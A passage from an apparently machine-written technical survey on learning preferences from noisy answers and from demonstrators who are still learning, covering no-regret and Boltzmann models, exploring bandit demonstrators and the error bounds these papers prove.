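The cautious factors don't change which candidate leads after a given set of answers. They only make the learner slower to report high confidence.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability assigned to the right candidate converges to 1 exponentially fast, but this theorem doesn't explain the result after 100 rounds. The proof uses only the progress from the 1% of questions about random pairs. With 19 candidates, p = 0.6 and a 5% allowance for failure, the bound becomes useful only after about four trillion questions.

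When the investor's true risk measure was not on the list, the learner selected a similar one. For example, an investor who cared about the average loss in the worst 5% of cases appeared to care about the average loss in the worst 10%.

The investor's errors were independent, and every answer was more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who consistently misreads one type of portfolio violates these assumptions. If the misreading affects most of the questions that separate two candidates, the learner will become confident in the wrong one, even if the person answers all other questions correctly.

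### Demonstrators who are still learning

Someone new to a streaming service may try many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers. They make many mistakes early on and fewer as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each film. Its results are purely theoretical.

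In their first model, the demonstrator has no regret, meaning that the total value lost over T rounds grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. If the same actions are available in every round, the learner can recommend whatever the demonstrator chose last. If no round can lose more than 1, the learner then loses at most 1 more in total than the demonstrator. For example, if the demonstrator loses 1,000 over a million rounds, the learner loses at most 1,001. The learner doesn't need to know how fast the demonstrator learns.

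When menus change, the last choice may not be available. But the demonstrator's total loss is the cumulative suboptimality D, so bounds in terms of D also cover demonstrators whose errors shrink over time. With 100 features and D = 1,000, Gupta and colleagues' method has a regret bound of about 3,130 against the optimal actions, or 0.003 per round over a million rounds.

The learner can't always infer how much the other actions are worth. Suppose there are three actions and the demonstrator always chooses the first. The values could be (1, 0, 0), or all three could be 1/3. The demonstrator has zero regret in both cases, and the learner receives the same data. The two sets of values are 0.82 apart, so in at least one case the learner's estimates must be wrong by an average of at least 0.41 per round, no matter how many rounds there are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that, in general,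 the learner can infer only the best action under this model.

The second model, the Boltzmann model, extends Bradley–Terry to more than two actions. The demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × the action's estimated value). Its estimates gradually become accurate, but it never stops randomly choosing worse actions, and how often it does so reveals how much worse they are.

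The learner estimates the actions' values from how often the demonstrator chooses each one. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B and β is 1. The demonstrator chooses at random for the first 100 rounds and then takes A 73% of the time. The learner estimates the difference at about 0.89 after 1,000 rounds and 0.99 after 10,000, because the random choices make up a shrinking share of the data.

If the demonstrator's total estimation error is of order √T, the learner's is too, up to a logarithmic factor. But the learner needs the correct value of β, which sets the level of noise in the demonstrator's choices. If it assumes β is 1 when the true value is 2, all its estimated differences between the actions' values are twice as large as they should be. The bound also gets worse when the demonstrator rarely chooses some action. For two actions whose values differ by 1, raising β from 1 to 5 reduces how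 often the demonstrator chooses the worse action from 27% to 0.7% of the time, and makes the bound on the error due to random choices about eight times as large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open question whether the learner can also guarantee good recommendations in this model. They conjecture a result that would imply a bound of order β√(nT) for n actions. Their theorem already implies a weaker guarantee once the demonstrator has tried every action. If every estimated value is within e of the true value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best one.

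Knowing how the demonstrator explores can make up for the information missing from the first model. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) considers demonstrators that use an algorithm to keep trying each action until there is strong evidence that it is worse. The algorithm abandons a very bad action sooner than a slightly worse one, so the number of tries reveals the difference in value.

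An observer can learn less this way from a better demonstrator. After N tries of an action, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√N) in estimating the action's value, and an efficient demonstrator tries a bad action only about log T times in T rounds. If the number of tries is exactly log T, this lower limit falls only from 0.017 to 0.012 when the run grows from a million rounds to a trillion.

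*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) estimates the demonstrator's current beliefs about the actions' values, not the true values. The method requires estimates of the demonstrator's choice probabilities and works only while the demonstrator is still exploring. Once the demonstrator has almost settled on one action, tiny errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the inferred beliefs, just as Bradley–Terry answers reveal little about the size of a large difference in value.
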